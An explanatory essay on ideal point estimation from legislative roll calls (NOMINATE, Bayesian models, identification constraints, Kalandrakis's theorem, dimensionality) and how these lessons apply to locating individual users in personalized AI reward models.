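# Locating individual users in learned value spaces: lessons from ideal point models

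## How a position is inferred from yes-or-no choices

Ideal point estimation is a family of statistical methods that infer people's positions from their choices. Political scientists developed most of these methods to study legislatures using roll calls, which are votes where each member's yes or no is recorded. Carroll's (2023) guide to the literature, *Ideal Point Estimation*, begins with a 1958 study of the US House of Representatives and then covers applications to courts, surveys, campaign donations and Twitter.

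AI researchers have recently taken up a similar problem. They ask users which of two AI responses is better, and from many such answers they try to learn what each user wants, not only what users want on average. Political scientists have studied how this kind of inference works and how it goes wrong for four decades. Much of what they found concerns people with unusual views, who also have the most to gain from an AI system that does not treat everyone as the average user.

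A legislator votes on a bill to raise the minimum wage. A user asks a chatbot about a sore knee and chooses between a two-line answer and a two-page one. Each has responded to one item, the general term for a roll call, a survey question or a pair of AI responses, but neither has stated their position. To infer it, the analyst assumes that people and options have positions in a latent space, which has one or more dimensions and can't be observed directly. The dimension might run from left to right for the legislator and from terse to thorough for the user. A person's ideal point is the position in that space where they would most like the outcome to be. A learned value space is a latent space that an AI system infers from many users' feedback and uses to represent what each of them prefers.

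### The standard model

Clinton, Jackman and Rivers (2004), in *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data*, set out a version that political scientists have used widely. Put the legislator at position x on a line. A "yes" would bring policy to position y, and a "no" would leave it at n. The legislator's utility, meaning how much they value an outcome, falls with the square of its distance from x, so an outcome twice as far away is four times as bad:

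utility of "yes" = −(x − y)² + noise

utility of "no" = −(x − n)² + noise

The noise stands for everything about the vote that position does not explain. The legislator votes yes when the first utility is larger than the second. Leaving the noise aside and subtracting gives

−(x − y)² + (x − n)² = 2xy − y² − 2xn + n² = 2(y − n)(x − (y + n)/2)

The two x² terms cancel, and what remains is a straight line in x. If the noise follows what statisticians call an extreme value distribution, the chance of a "yes" is a logistic function of this difference, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. (Clinton and colleagues mostly assume normal noise, which gives a curve of almost the same shape.)

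P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(x − a))), where a = (y + n)/2 and b = 2(y − n)

The number a is the cutpoint, the position halfway between the two options, where a person is equally likely to give either answer. The number b is the discrimination, which measures how sharply the answers separate people on either side of the cutpoint. In the general version, b is 2(y − n) divided by the spread of the noise, so b is large when the options lie far apart or when there is little noise. The analyst cannot distinguish these two causes using votes alone, and can therefore recover a and b for each bill, but not y and n without further assumptions.

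For example, suppose y is 1 and n is 0, so that a is 0.5 and b is 2. A person at 0.5 is equally far from both options and says yes half the time. A person at 2 is one unit from "yes" and two units from "no". The squared distances are 1 and 4, so the difference is 4 − 1 = 3, and the logistic function of 3 gives about a 95% chance of a "yes". For a person at −1, the difference is 1 − 4 = −3, and the chance of a "yes" is about 5%.

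The model gives the probability of a vote from a legislator's position, but the analyst has to infer the position from the votes. Suppose three bills have cutpoints at −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, each with a discrimination of 2, and a legislator votes yes, yes and no. The analyst can multiply the probabilities of those three votes at any candidate position. The product is 0.19 at 0, 0.51 at 1 and 0.25 at 2, and the best estimate is just above 1, where the product peaks. If the legislator instead votes yes on all three, the product keeps growing as the position moves right, so there is no finite best estimate. Something other than the votes then has to keep the estimate finite. Clinton and Jackman (2009), in *To Simulate or NOMINATE?*, note this problem for members with extreme voting records.

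In practice the analyst does not know the cutpoints either. If either the bills' parameters or the legislators' positions were known, finding the other would be an ordinary regression. The procedure of Clinton and colleagues starts from arbitrary values and alternates between these two regressions. The votes do not determine the line's zero, unit or direction, so the analyst sets these by convention. The method is the same with more than one dimension, except that x becomes a list of coordinates, b a direction, and the cutpoint a line or a plane that divides the space.

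Educational testing uses the same equation, called the two-parameter item response model. There x is a student's ability, and the item is an exam question with a difficulty and a discrimination. Testers are mostly interested in the questions, whereas political scientists are mostly interested in the people.

### When the answer rises and when it peaks

In the example above, the legislator at 2 votes yes more often (95%) than the legislator at 1 (73%), even though the bill sits exactly at 1 and the legislator at 2 would prefer one further to the right. This happens because a vote compares the bill with the status quo, and as a person moves right, the status quo gets worse for them faster than the bill does. So when the choice is between two options, the probability of a yes vote only rises, or only falls, as position moves right, although each person's preference peaks at a single point. A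 model with this property is called a monotone model.

When people approve or reject a single option, rather than choose between two, those with opposite views can give the same answer. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery (2023), in *Ends Against the Middle*, give the example of a survey that asks people whether they are fine with the current level of immigration enforcement. Moderates agree, while conservatives who want more enforcement and liberals who want less both disagree. Unfolding models allow for this by assuming that approval peaks near a person's own position and falls off on both sides. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery suggest that many scholars are unaware of the distinction between unfolding and standard models because the two coincide for choices between two options, which is what a roll call is supposed to be.

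The relation between them is easy to see in a model from *Logit unfolding choice models for binary data* (2024), which places the "yes" position between two different "no" positions. Keep "yes" at 1 and "no" at 0, and add a second "no" at 2 for people who reject the proposal because it does not go far enough. The chances of a "yes" become:

| Person's position | "No" at 0 only | "No" at 0 and at 2 |
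|---|---|---|
| −1 | 5% | 5% |
| 0 | 27% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 47% |
| 1 | 73% | 58% |
| 2 | 95% | 27% |
| 3 | 99% | 5% |

Adding the second "no" barely changes the chance of a "yes" for people on the left, but for a person at 3 it cuts that chance from near certainty to one in twenty. As the second "no" moves toward infinity, the probabilities return to those in the middle column, so the standard model is the special case in which nobody rejects a proposal for being too mild.

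An analyst who applies the monotone model to answers of the second kind will read a "no" from someone on the far right as a sign that they are on the left. The analyst can't always tell from the form of the question whether this can happen. A roll call sets a bill against the status quo, but members at the extremes sometimes vote against bills that would move policy their way, which is how the most liberal House Democrats later came to look like moderates. Lei and Rodriguez (2026) consider the monotone assumption sensible for a school test, where more ability should only help, but possibly too restrictive for politics or marketing. They warn that adding dimensions often fails to fix the poor fit and makes the results harder to interpret.

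Unfolding is the older idea. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery trace it to a 1950 paper by the psychologist Clyde Coombs, though according to his National Academy of Sciences biographical memoir (2024), his central ideas on the subject are in a 1952 paper. Coombs worked with rankings. If options A, B and C lie on a line at 0, 1 and 3, and people rank the nearest option first, a person at 1.2 ranks them B, A, C, and a person at 2.5 ranks them C, B, A. If the line were a strip of paper folded at a person's ideal point, the order of the options outward from the fold would be that person's ranking. The researcher gets only the folded strips, one for each person, and has to unfold them into a single line that fits everyone. Nobody on the line can rank B last, because B lies between the other two, so two of the six possible rankings should never occur. If many people give those rankings, a single line is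 the wrong space for them.

### NOMINATE and the Bayesian model

The standard scores for members of the US Congress come from NOMINATE, a family of methods that the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal introduced in the 1980s. As Lewis and Poole describe it, NOMINATE produces an ideal point for each legislator and two points for each roll call, one for each outcome. The model of Clinton and colleagues uses the same setup. The main difference is that utility in NOMINATE follows a bell curve around the ideal point instead of a parabola.

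Carroll, Lewis and colleagues (2012), in *The Structure of Utility in Spatial Models of Voting*, illustrate the difference between quadratic and bell-shaped utility with a vote on fighter jets. A legislator who wants to build none must choose between 1,000 jets and 998. With quadratic utility, the legislator perceives an enormous difference between the options, because their squared distances from zero differ by 3,996, compared with only 236 for a choice between 60 jets and 58. With bell-shaped utility, the legislator is almost indifferent, because both options are so far from zero. NOMINATE uses bell-shaped utility, so the chance of choosing the nearer option falls back toward one half as both options move far from the legislator's position, and the response curve is not strictly monotone at the extremes.

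The bell curve describes legislators' utility in Congress better than the quadratic does. Carroll and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two shapes and found that utility was very nearly bell-shaped through almost all of Congress's history. They also found that the choice of shape has little effect on the ideal points. Clinton and Jackman, who prefer the quadratic version, agree that the two methods nearly always give the same positions and tend to differ at the extremes when they disagree.

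The methods also differ statistically. NOMINATE searches for the positions that best fit the votes. The Bayesian model combines the votes with a prior (an assumption about which positions are plausible before seeing any votes) and returns a range of plausible positions for each member.

### From one reward to a position for each user

Developers of AI systems use choices for a different purpose. They want a language model that has already learned from large amounts of text to give responses that people like, so they show people a prompt with two responses and record which one each person picks. They use these choices to train a reward model, which scores how good any response is. They then use the scores to train the language model further or to pick the best of several drafts.

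The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If response A has reward r(A) and response B has reward r(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The Bradley-Terry model uses the same logistic curve. Rewards of 2 for A and 1 for B give A a 73% chance of being preferred, and so do rewards of 12 and 11. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), training a reward model amounts to logistic regression on reward differences, and the reward is not an absolute measurement. Bradley-Terry remains a common way to train models that output a single score, though *IRPM* (2026) belongs to a newer line of work on reward models that write out their judgments as text.

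The standard reward model does not represent the person who is choosing. *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) describes the method as assuming one universal preference and treating disagreement as noise. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives an example in which one user prefers a formal response and another prefers a casual one. The shared model gives both responses about the same score, which helps neither user.

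When users split unevenly, the smaller group does worse. Suppose 70 of 100 users always pick the formal response and 30 always pick the casual one. The best-fitting difference in reward is the logarithm of 70/30, about 0.85, and the model predicts that every user has a 70% chance of picking the formal response, though each user's actual chance is either 100% or 0%. A system that delivers the higher-scoring response will give all 100 users the formal one.

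The obvious remedy is to let the reward depend on the user. In *PerSPL* (2026), the score takes three inputs (the prompt, the response and the user), and the Bradley-Terry formula is otherwise unchanged. A developer could train a separate model for each person, but Chen and colleagues point out that this takes a lot of data from that person and yields nothing that carries over to anyone else. So personalized systems usually share most of the model among all users and keep only a small part for each one, often a user vector, which is a list of numbers representing that user. The system can then use a few answers to get a vector for an unseen user, whose choices played no role in training the shared part.

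Chen and colleagues go further by returning to Coombs's idea that each user has an ideal point and prefers whichever response is nearer to it. With squared straight-line distance and a logistic curve, this gives the same equation as the one for legislators, because the squared terms in the user's position cancel and the chance of picking one response depends on which side of the midpoint the user is on. In *One for All*, Canal, Mason and Vinayak (2022) had already learned an ideal point for each user together with a shared measure of distance, and tested this approach on people's judgments of colors. The link to political science is already known in the field, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) draws it explicitly.

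If the mathematics of ideal point models carries over to learned value spaces, the probability that a user prefers one response to another should be monotone in the user's position. The probability of a thumbs-down on a single response may not be, because one user may dislike the response for being too long and another for being too short.

### How far the analogy goes

The rule that turns positions into choices is close to identical in the two fields. The data are much less alike.

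The largest difference is that every legislator in a chamber faces the same recorded votes, so the analyst can learn where a bill lies from who voted for it. In the set-up of Chen and colleagues, each user answers their own set of pairs, and two users may have none in common. A neural network shared by all users therefore has to compute each response's position from its text. This lets the reward model score a response that nobody has rated, whereas Clinton and Jackman concede that neither the Bayesian model nor NOMINATE can predict votes outside the sample. But if the network misses some quality that only a few users care about, their choices on that point will look like noise, however consistent they are.

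Users also give far fewer answers than senators do. The 105th Senate held 534 non-unanimous roll calls in the late 1990s, and a senator with good attendance voted on most of them. In *PerSPL*, a new user has a small set of comparisons.

Not every comparison is informative. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that if the rejected responses are all obviously bad, a reward model may learn coarse preferences about format and miss subtler distinctions. For locating a user, a pair with an obviously bad response is like a unanimous vote, which Clinton and colleagues exclude from their analysis because it doesn't distinguish one voter from another.

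A legislator's vote may not reflect the legislator's own preference. Legislators vote in public, under pressure from party leaders and watched by voters, and they sometimes trade votes. Clinton and colleagues list party discipline and vote trading among the things the basic model leaves out. An estimated ideal point is therefore the position implied by a member's votes, which may not be what the member believes. A user who picks a response at home has no party leader to satisfy, so the choice may better reflect what that person wants. But users' choices may also follow a weaker pattern, because parties give members a reason to vote alike on many unrelated questions and nothing comparable organizes people's tastes in chatbot answers.

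Many of the choices in AI datasets come from paid raters. Unlike users at home, they often work from a rubric, a set of instructions on what counts as a good response. Chen and colleagues complain that rigid rubrics remove the differences between people from current datasets. A rubric constrains raters somewhat as party discipline constrains legislators. If raters follow it faithfully, no model can recover from their answers what each would have preferred without it.

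## The Bayesian roll-call model: what votes can and cannot determine

In the 106th House of Representatives (1999–2000), 440 members cast 444,326 votes on 1,073 non-unanimous roll calls. When Clinton and colleagues placed those members on a single line, their Bayesian model predicted 89.9% of the votes correctly, and 94% of the roll calls separated members along the line. The positions correlated at 0.996 with NOMINATE's. NOMINATE drops lopsided votes, so it used only 871 of the roll calls and gave no position to a member who resigned after casting 19 votes. The Bayesian model used all 1,073 roll calls, which helped it distinguish among the most liberal Democrats.

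A one-dimensional map can summarize many votes. But other maps predict exactly the same votes, so the analyst has to choose among them on grounds other than the votes.

### Fitting the model

For the 105th Senate, even a one-dimensional model has 1,168 unknowns: 100 positions and two numbers for each roll call. Clinton and colleagues usually give each position a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and the roll-call numbers a much wider prior with a variance of about 25. With hundreds of votes per member, these priors have little effect, and the results appeared insensitive to them. They matter for a member with few votes or an extreme record.

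The two alternating regressions require a continuous outcome, but a vote is only a yes or a no. So in each round the computer draws a utility difference consistent with each vote (positive for a "yes", negative for a "no"). After enough rounds, the simulated positions, or draws, show the range of plausible positions, called the posterior distribution. For the 106th Senate, half a million rounds took about three hours on a desktop computer, and the researchers kept the draws from every thousandth round.

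### Different positions, same votes

The table starts with the earlier bill, which has a cutpoint a of 0.5 and a discrimination b of 2, and three people at −1, 0.5 and 2. Each row changes all the positions x, then adjusts the bill so that each person's b(x − a) stays the same.

| Change | Positions | a | b | Chances of a "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1, 0.5, 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 5%, 50%, 95% |
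| Add 10 | 9, 10.5, 12 | 10.5 | 2 | 5%, 50%, 95% |
| Multiply by 10 | −10, 5, 20 | 5 | 0.2 | 5%, 50%, 95% |
| Multiply by −1 | 1, −0.5, −2 | −0.5 | −2 | 5%, 50%, 95% |

More votes don't help, because the analyst can adjust the additional bills in the same way. On a line this is not much of a problem, because the middle person stays halfway between the other two in every row. Clinton and colleagues compare it to choosing between Fahrenheit and centigrade.

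In two dimensions the ambiguity is worse. Each legislator has two coordinates, and so does each bill's direction. The model multiplies matching coordinates, adds the products, and then subtracts a number for the bill. For a legislator at (1, 2) and a bill with direction (3, 1), the sum is 3 + 2 = 5. If the analyst rotates the space by 90 degrees, the legislator moves to (−2, 1) and the direction to (−1, 3), and the sum is again 5. The analyst can also slant the space by adding each legislator's second coordinate to the first. This moves the legislator to (3, 2), and changing the bill's direction to (3, −2) keeps the sum at 5.

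Clinton and colleagues prove that multiplying the legislators' positions by any invertible matrix (one whose effect another matrix can undo) leaves the probability of every possible voting record unchanged, provided that the inverse change is applied to the bills. Such a matrix can slant the space, which, unlike turning it, changes the distances between legislators. Two legislators who are close together on one map can therefore be far apart on another that fits the votes equally well.

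In s dimensions, the analyst must impose s(s + 1) independent restrictions, because a matrix has s² entries and the choice of origin adds s more numbers. Douglas Rivers worked out the exact conditions in a 2003 paper. Fixing all the coordinates of s + 1 people supplies enough restrictions. On a line this takes two people, and in a plane it takes three who are not all on one line.

Fewer constraints are needed when the data are distances. Bakker and Poole illustrate this in *Bayesian Metric Multidimensional Scaling* (2013) with the driving distances between five American cities. You can slide, turn or mirror a map rebuilt from those distances without changing them, but you can't stretch or slant it. In a separate note on identification, Bakker and Poole put the number of constraints that fix the origin and the rotation at s(s + 1)/2, half of Rivers's number. Each axis can still point either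 way, which leaves 2^s mirror images.

| Dimensions | Numbers to fix with votes | Numbers to fix with distances | Mirror images that remain with distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 12 | 6 | 8 |

Bakker and Poole applied this to the Senate of 1967–68. They converted the percentage of votes on which each pair of senators agreed into a distance, with full agreement at 0 and 50% agreement at 1. They fixed the two-dimensional map by placing Senator Hill of Alabama at the origin and setting one coordinate of President Johnson, whom they treated as a senator, to zero. This took half as many constraints as the roll-call model needs, even though the distances also came from votes, because Bakker and Poole assumed that disagreement measures distance. That assumption settles the stretching and slanting that the roll-call model leaves open.

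### What the remedies assume

The simplest remedy is to choose anchors, people whose positions the analyst sets by hand. For the 105th Senate, Clinton and colleagues put Edward Kennedy, a liberal Democrat, at −1 and Jesse Helms, a conservative Republican, at 1. In one dimension, this assumes little more than that Kennedy is to the left of Helms.

Fixing three anchors in a plane assumes much more. If an analyst puts three senators at the corners of an equilateral triangle, the results will show them equally far apart however they voted, and everyone else's positions will be stretched or slanted to fit. The votes can't be used to test this choice, because a linear change can carry the corners of any triangle to those of any other. Sohn (2017), in *Measuring Ideology, Dimensionality and Polarization in Politics*, objects to anchors on these grounds. With four anchors in three dimensions, Sohn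 finds 12 possible orderings of the anchors on each dimension, not counting reversals, and so 1,728 combinations across the three dimensions. The analyst has to pick one before knowing what the dimensions mean.

A prior is a softer constraint. If positions come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the origin and the size of a unit are roughly fixed. Jackman (2001), in *Multidimensional Analysis of Roll Call Data via Bayesian Simulation*, notes that this does not fix the orientation, and counts eight equivalent solutions in two dimensions, because each axis can flip and the two can swap. This count seems too low, because the prior has the same shape in every direction. Unless something else fixes the angle, a solution rotated by 10 degrees fits as well as one rotated by 90.

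Jackman prefers to fix the orientation with reference bills. The analyst assumes, for example, that a certain bill separates legislators on the first dimension and not at all on the second. This gives the axes a meaning from the start, but that meaning depends on the analyst's judgment of what the bill was about. That judgment is often easier to make than deciding where three senators belong in a plane.

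Even in one dimension, votes don't determine which end of the scale is positive. If a simulation visits both mirror-image solutions, everyone's average position is zero. Bafumi, Gelman and colleagues (2005), in *Practical Issues in Implementing and Understanding Bayesian Ideal Point Estimation*, discuss this problem for Supreme Court justices from 1954 to 2000. An analyst could require Antonin Scalia's position to be positive, but the same rule for a centrist such as Sandra Day O'Connor would keep part of each solution instead of selecting one. They propose letting each justice's expected position depend on the nominating president's party, and requiring Republican nominees to be further right on average. They also suggest checking whether the simulated values of the restricted quantity pile up against zero, which would indicate that the constraint is arbitrary.

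The analyst can also let the positions shift during the simulation and correct them afterwards. Bafumi and colleagues subtract the average position from everyone's, divide by the standard deviation, and adjust the case parameters to match. This leaves the predictions unchanged and helps the simulation converge faster. Bakker and Poole compare each simulated map with a target map and flip its axes where necessary. These steps don't require fixing anyone's position in advance, but they measure positions relative to the group, which makes it harder to compare two groups or periods.

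Clinton and colleagues estimated senators' positions before and after James Jeffords left the Republican Party in May 2001, which gave the Democrats control of the Senate. They estimated the two periods separately, using 148 votes from before the switch and 349 from after it, and set the mean to 0 and the variance to 1 in each. Jeffords moved left, as expected. Tom Daschle, who became majority leader, moved from about 10th from the left to about 41st. But these movements are relative to other senators. The results would be identical if all the senators had also moved right by the same amount, or if the bills had moved left instead. To distinguish these possibilities, the analyst would have to find bills with the same two options in both periods, or assume that certain senators did not move.

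Sohn builds the constraints into the estimation. The dimensions must be uncorrelated, and each has a separate weight that measures how much of the voting it explains. The analyst then doesn't have to choose anchors, and the weights are easy to read. But if senators' economic and social views are correlated, two uncorrelated axes can't correspond to both.

Some of the analyst's assumptions are about politics, and they change what the estimated positions mean. In the 105th Senate, the standard model finds no overlap between the parties. Clinton and colleagues then added a term for each close vote that shifts all Democrats toward yea or nay relative to Republicans. Ninety-three of the 277 close votes showed such a shift, and once the model allowed for it, the most conservative Democrat had about the same position as the most liberal Republicans. The votes alone could not separate party pressure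 from conviction, so the researchers had to assume that there was no net pressure on lopsided votes and use those to compare the parties. If leaders also pressure members on lopsided votes, the estimated gap between the parties still includes some of the effect of that pressure.

### Kalandrakis's theorem

All these remedies assume a particular shape for people's utility. Kalandrakis (2006), in *Roll Call Data and Ideal Points*, asked what analysts can still learn from votes if they assume only that utility is strictly concave. Each legislator then has at most one best position, and each further step away from it in the same direction lowers utility by more than the last. Utility can fall much faster on one side than on the other. As in the standard models, the options can lie anywhere.

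Under these assumptions, votes carry no information about ideal points. Kalandrakis proves that for any voting record and any assignment of ideal points, there are option positions and concave utilities for the legislators that explain every vote without noise. This holds in one dimension and for any number of votes.

A single vote shows how this can happen. Lee's ideal point is −1 and Ray's is 1, and they choose between a "no" at −2 and a "yes" at 2. If both have symmetric utility, each prefers the nearer option, so Lee votes no and Ray votes yes. But suppose Lee's utility falls by 10 for each unit that policy moves to the left of −1, and by only 1 for each unit to the right. Lee then loses 10 under the "no" and 3 under the "yes", so Lee votes yes. If Ray's losses are the reverse, Ray votes no. Strict concavity requires the losses to curve slightly, but a slight curve doesn't change either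 vote. An analyst who assumes symmetry will conclude that Lee is to the right of Ray.

For many votes, Kalandrakis puts one option from each pair in one stretch of the line and the other options in a separate stretch, in reverse order. Every pair can then work like the one above. To illustrate, Kalandrakis takes six senators from the 108th Senate, with NOMINATE scores from 675 roll calls. The most liberal and the most conservative move to the far left together, and the two most moderate move to the far right. With these positions, concave utilities can reproduce all 675 votes.

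Parametric models, which assume a specific formula for utility, can infer positions from votes because the formula is symmetric. If utility falls by the same amount at the same distance in either direction, everyone switches at the midpoint between the two options, so a "yes" places a person on one side of it. But the estimated positions then depend on symmetry, which the votes cannot confirm. Kalandrakis warns that the estimates can't be defended on the grounds that they look reasonable, since that only means they agree with what people already believed. The estimates are still a good summary of who votes with whom, but inferring that two people who vote alike also want the same policy requires assuming symmetry.

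The theorem shows only that the rearranged Senate is possible. For it to be the true one, senators' utilities would have to be lopsided in just the right way, and the options would have to lie in just the right order, to produce what looks like an ordinary left-right split. There is no reason to expect that. Milder asymmetry is plausible, though. A senator might tolerate a tax cut that is too large much more easily than one that is too small, and the model would then place this senator too far to the right.

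The result changes when the analyst knows where the options are. On a line, the option a person rejects cannot lie between their ideal point and the option they chose. Someone who picks 1 over 0 must have an ideal point above 0, and if they also pick 2 over 3, it must be below 3. Assuming symmetric preferences would narrow this range to between 0.5 and 2.5, but the wider range holds without that assumption. Kalandrakis suggests asking experts where bills lie, and notes that on a line the order of the bills is enough. *Rationalizable voting* (Kalandrakis, 2010) shows that in two or more dimensions, knowing that the same option appeared in several votes does not help if its position is unknown.

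### How uncertain a position is

Early NOMINATE scores came with standard errors that Poole and Rosenthal described as invalid. To save computation, they had treated the estimated bill parameters as exact, so the standard errors left out uncertainty about the bills. In 2004 Lewis and Poole replaced this method with a parametric bootstrap. The analyst fits the model, then repeatedly uses it to generate an artificial set of votes and estimates all the positions again from those votes. The spread of a legislator's estimated positions across the repetitions is the standard error.

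In the Bayesian model, the spread of the simulated draws measures the uncertainty in each senator's position. Each draw contains a position for every senator, so the analyst can also count how often a claim about the senators is true. In the 106th Senate, Clinton and colleagues found that Susan Collins was the 50th senator from the left in 98% of the draws. The 33rd senator matters when a liberal president vetoes a bill, because an override needs two thirds of the votes. Twenty-two senators had a discernible chance of being the 33rd, and none had more than a 12% chance, but the 33rd senator's position hardly varied across draws.

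Legislators at the ideological extremes are harder to place precisely. After Jeffords's switch, Paul Wellstone, who was far to the left, had the largest estimated move, ahead of Jeffords himself. But Wellstone's position was estimated so imprecisely that there was only a 28% chance that he had really moved the most.

Both methods are slow on large data sets. Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Ideal Point Estimation via Variational EM with Pólya-Gamma Identity*, get standard errors without repeatedly refitting the model. They use the curvature of the likelihood, which is how quickly the fit worsens as a position moves away from its best estimate. An earlier shortcut replaced the logistic curve with a simpler lower bound. It estimated positions well, but the bound has a different curvature, so the standard errors were inaccurate. Seo and colleagues rewrite the logistic curve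 exactly and approximate only at a later step, where they treat the unobserved quantities as independent. In the 112th Congress, their standard errors closely matched the bootstrap's and took much less computation. They caution that the independence assumption could still distort both the positions and the errors.

These error bars do not account for the possibility that the model's assumptions are wrong. The bootstrap generates its artificial votes from the fitted model, so it cannot detect lopsided utility or pressure from party leaders. The constraints also affect the error bars. When the analyst fixes a senator's position to anchor the scale, that senator's error bar is zero, and the uncertainty moves to the other senators' positions.

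### User vectors have the same problem

Many personalized reward models compute the reward for a response as w·f(x), where x is the response together with its prompt, w is the user vector, f(x) is a list of numbers of the same length that a shared network computes from the text, and the dot means "multiply matching entries and add". With the Bradley-Terry formula, the chance that a user prefers one response to another depends on w·(f(x₁) − f(x₂)). This is the roll-call model with the user in place of the legislator and f(x₁) − f(x₂) in place of the bill's direction.

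The proof of Clinton and colleagues therefore applies here too. For any invertible matrix A, multiplying w by A and f by the inverse of A's transpose leaves every reward the same, because the two changes cancel. This change is possible whenever the network's last layer is linear and unrestricted.

Suppose the features of two responses differ by (1, −0.5). A developer then multiplies the second number in every user vector by 10 and divides the second feature by 10, so the features now differ by (1, −0.05).

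| User | Vector before | Vector after | Reward difference, before and after | Chance of picking the first response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (1, 1) | (1, 10) | 0.5 | 62% |
| Ben | (1, 3) | (1, 30) | −0.5 | 38% |
| Cleo | (4, 1) | (4, 10) | 3.5 | 97% |

Before the change, Ana is closer to Ben (a distance of 2) than to Cleo (3). Afterwards, she is 20 from Ben and still 3 from Cleo. A developer looking for groups of similar users, or for users with unusual tastes, could group Ana with Ben in one version and treat Ben as an outlier in the other, and users' choices could not be used to tell which version is right.

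In a roll-call model, each bill has its own intercept, which can offset a shift in everyone's position. The model w·f(x) has no such term, so it has s² free numbers instead of s(s + 1). If the developer adds a general score for each response that is the same for all users, that score can offset the shift, and the count returns to Rivers's s(s + 1).

This is harmless as long as the system uses the vectors only to score responses, but it matters when someone interprets them. A reader who names the first axis "formality" assumes that the axes are in the right place, and any rotation would mix formality with something else. Training often penalizes large numbers in the user vectors and the network. This works somewhat like Jackman's prior, discouraging extreme stretching but usually leaving every rotation possible.

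Comparing users' vectors between training runs is also unsafe. Two runs on the same data can make identical predictions with different vectors, so a user whose vector changed after retraining may not have changed. Developers can feed the same responses to both networks and find the linear change that best maps one set of features onto the other. This is equivalent to finding bills with the same options in both periods, which students of Congress mostly can't do. The method assumes that both networks learned to represent the same qualities. If the second network missed a quality that only a few users care about, no linear change can recover it.

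A safer way to compare two users is by the choices the model predicts for them. The developer takes a fixed set of response pairs and counts how often the model predicts that both users will pick the same response. Changing the axes does not affect this count, but it does depend on the pairs, so two users who differ only on medical advice will look identical if none of the pairs is about medicine.

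### Does it help that responses can be read?

Kalandrakis's theorem loses its force when the positions of the options are known. But an analyst can read an AI response, or the text of a bill, without knowing its position on the scale that matters to the person choosing.

Some qualities, such as length, already have a scale. If a user prefers a 200-word response to both a 50-word one and an 800-word one, then their ideal length is between 50 and 800 words, provided that the responses are otherwise equal and the user's preference is concave in length. This holds whether or not the user minds long answers more than short ones.

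The features f(x) do not provide such a scale by themselves, because the network learned them from the same choices it is meant to explain. They are more constrained than the options in the theorem, since the same text always gets the same features and similar texts tend to get similar ones. But a flexible enough network can still offset a change in the users' positions with a change in the responses' features.

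Developers, however, can write the options themselves, which political scientists cannot do with bills. They can take one answer, write a longer version that says the same thing, and require the pair to differ only on the length axis. This works like Jackman's reference bill, but the assumption is much better justified. Warmth and caution have no equivalent of a word count, so developers would have to ask people to rank the responses, as Kalandrakis proposes for bills, and people who disagree about what counts as warm would produce different scales.

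## The US Congress: how many dimensions to keep

The proof that votes leave the axes undetermined takes the number of dimensions as given. In practice the analyst has to choose that number, and two teams that studied the same congressional votes chose differently. In *Patterns of Congressional Voting*, Poole and Rosenthal (1990) concluded that one dimension accounts for most voting in Congress and that a second adds a little. In *Linear Probability Models of the Demand for Attributes*, Heckman and Snyder (1996) concluded that more dimensions are needed, and their method usually gives at least five.

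Many theories of Congress depend on the number of dimensions. If positions lie exactly on a line, no alternative can defeat the middle legislator's position in a majority vote. Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks (2014) point out in *Polarization and Ideology* that this result no longer holds if the space departs even slightly from a line. Heckman and Snyder judged their own estimate of the number of dimensions too high for the median voter model to describe Congress.

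### One or two dimensions

Poole and Rosenthal fitted a version of NOMINATE to nearly every recorded vote from 1789 to 1985, about 10.4 million individual choices. For the Senate, with each member's position held constant over a career, the results were:

| Model | Choices classified correctly | Proportional reduction in error |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess the majority | about 66% | 0 |
| One dimension | 80.0% | 0.41 |
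| Two dimensions | 83.6% | 0.52 |
| Three dimensions | 84.1% | 0.53 |

The last column corrects for easy votes. On a 60–40 vote, always guessing the majority produces 40 errors, so a model that makes 10 errors has a proportional reduction in error of (40 − 10)/40 = 0.75. On a 95–5 vote, a model that predicts "yes" for everyone is right 95% of the time and scores 0. To calculate the aggregate proportional reduction in error (APRE) for many votes, the analyst adds up the minority votes and the errors before dividing.

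The second dimension removes 18% of the errors that the first leaves, and the third removes another 3%. When Poole and Rosenthal let positions drift over time, a third dimension added 1.0 percentage point of accuracy but required 77,479 more parameters, so they decided not to keep it.

The economist Kenneth Koford objected that one dimension will seem to fit well even when there are several, because it partly predicts any vote that is not at right angles to it. In response, Poole and Rosenthal calculated how well one dimension would do if legislators were spread evenly over a disc and votes divided them in every direction, with as many errors as in the actual two-dimensional results. It would classify only 69.4% of choices correctly, compared with the actual figure of about 80%. They also found that the second dimension by itself correctly classified 70.8% of choices in the House, barely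 better than the 66.7% from always guessing the majority side, while the first dimension classified 84.3%.

Votes on different subjects also placed members in similar positions. Poole and Rosenthal divided the 1,540 votes of the 1977–78 House into four groups by subject and estimated members' positions in one dimension from each group. The distances between members correlated at about 0.9 among the three mainly domestic groups, and at 0.72 to 0.80 between foreign policy and the others.

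There were exceptions. In the House of 1959–60, adding a second dimension raised the proportional reduction in error on ten civil liberties votes from 0.21 to 0.71, but ten votes hardly affect the average for a whole Congress. In the House of 1851–52, during the conflict over slavery, even a four-dimensional model correctly classified only 78% of choices. Poole and Rosenthal concluded that voting either fits a space with few dimensions or is spatially chaotic.

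### At least five

Heckman and Snyder used quadratic utility, as Clinton and colleagues later did, but assumed a different kind of noise, in which every value between −m and m is equally likely. If D is the utility of "yes" minus the utility of "no" before adding noise, then

P(yes) = 1/2 + D/(2m)

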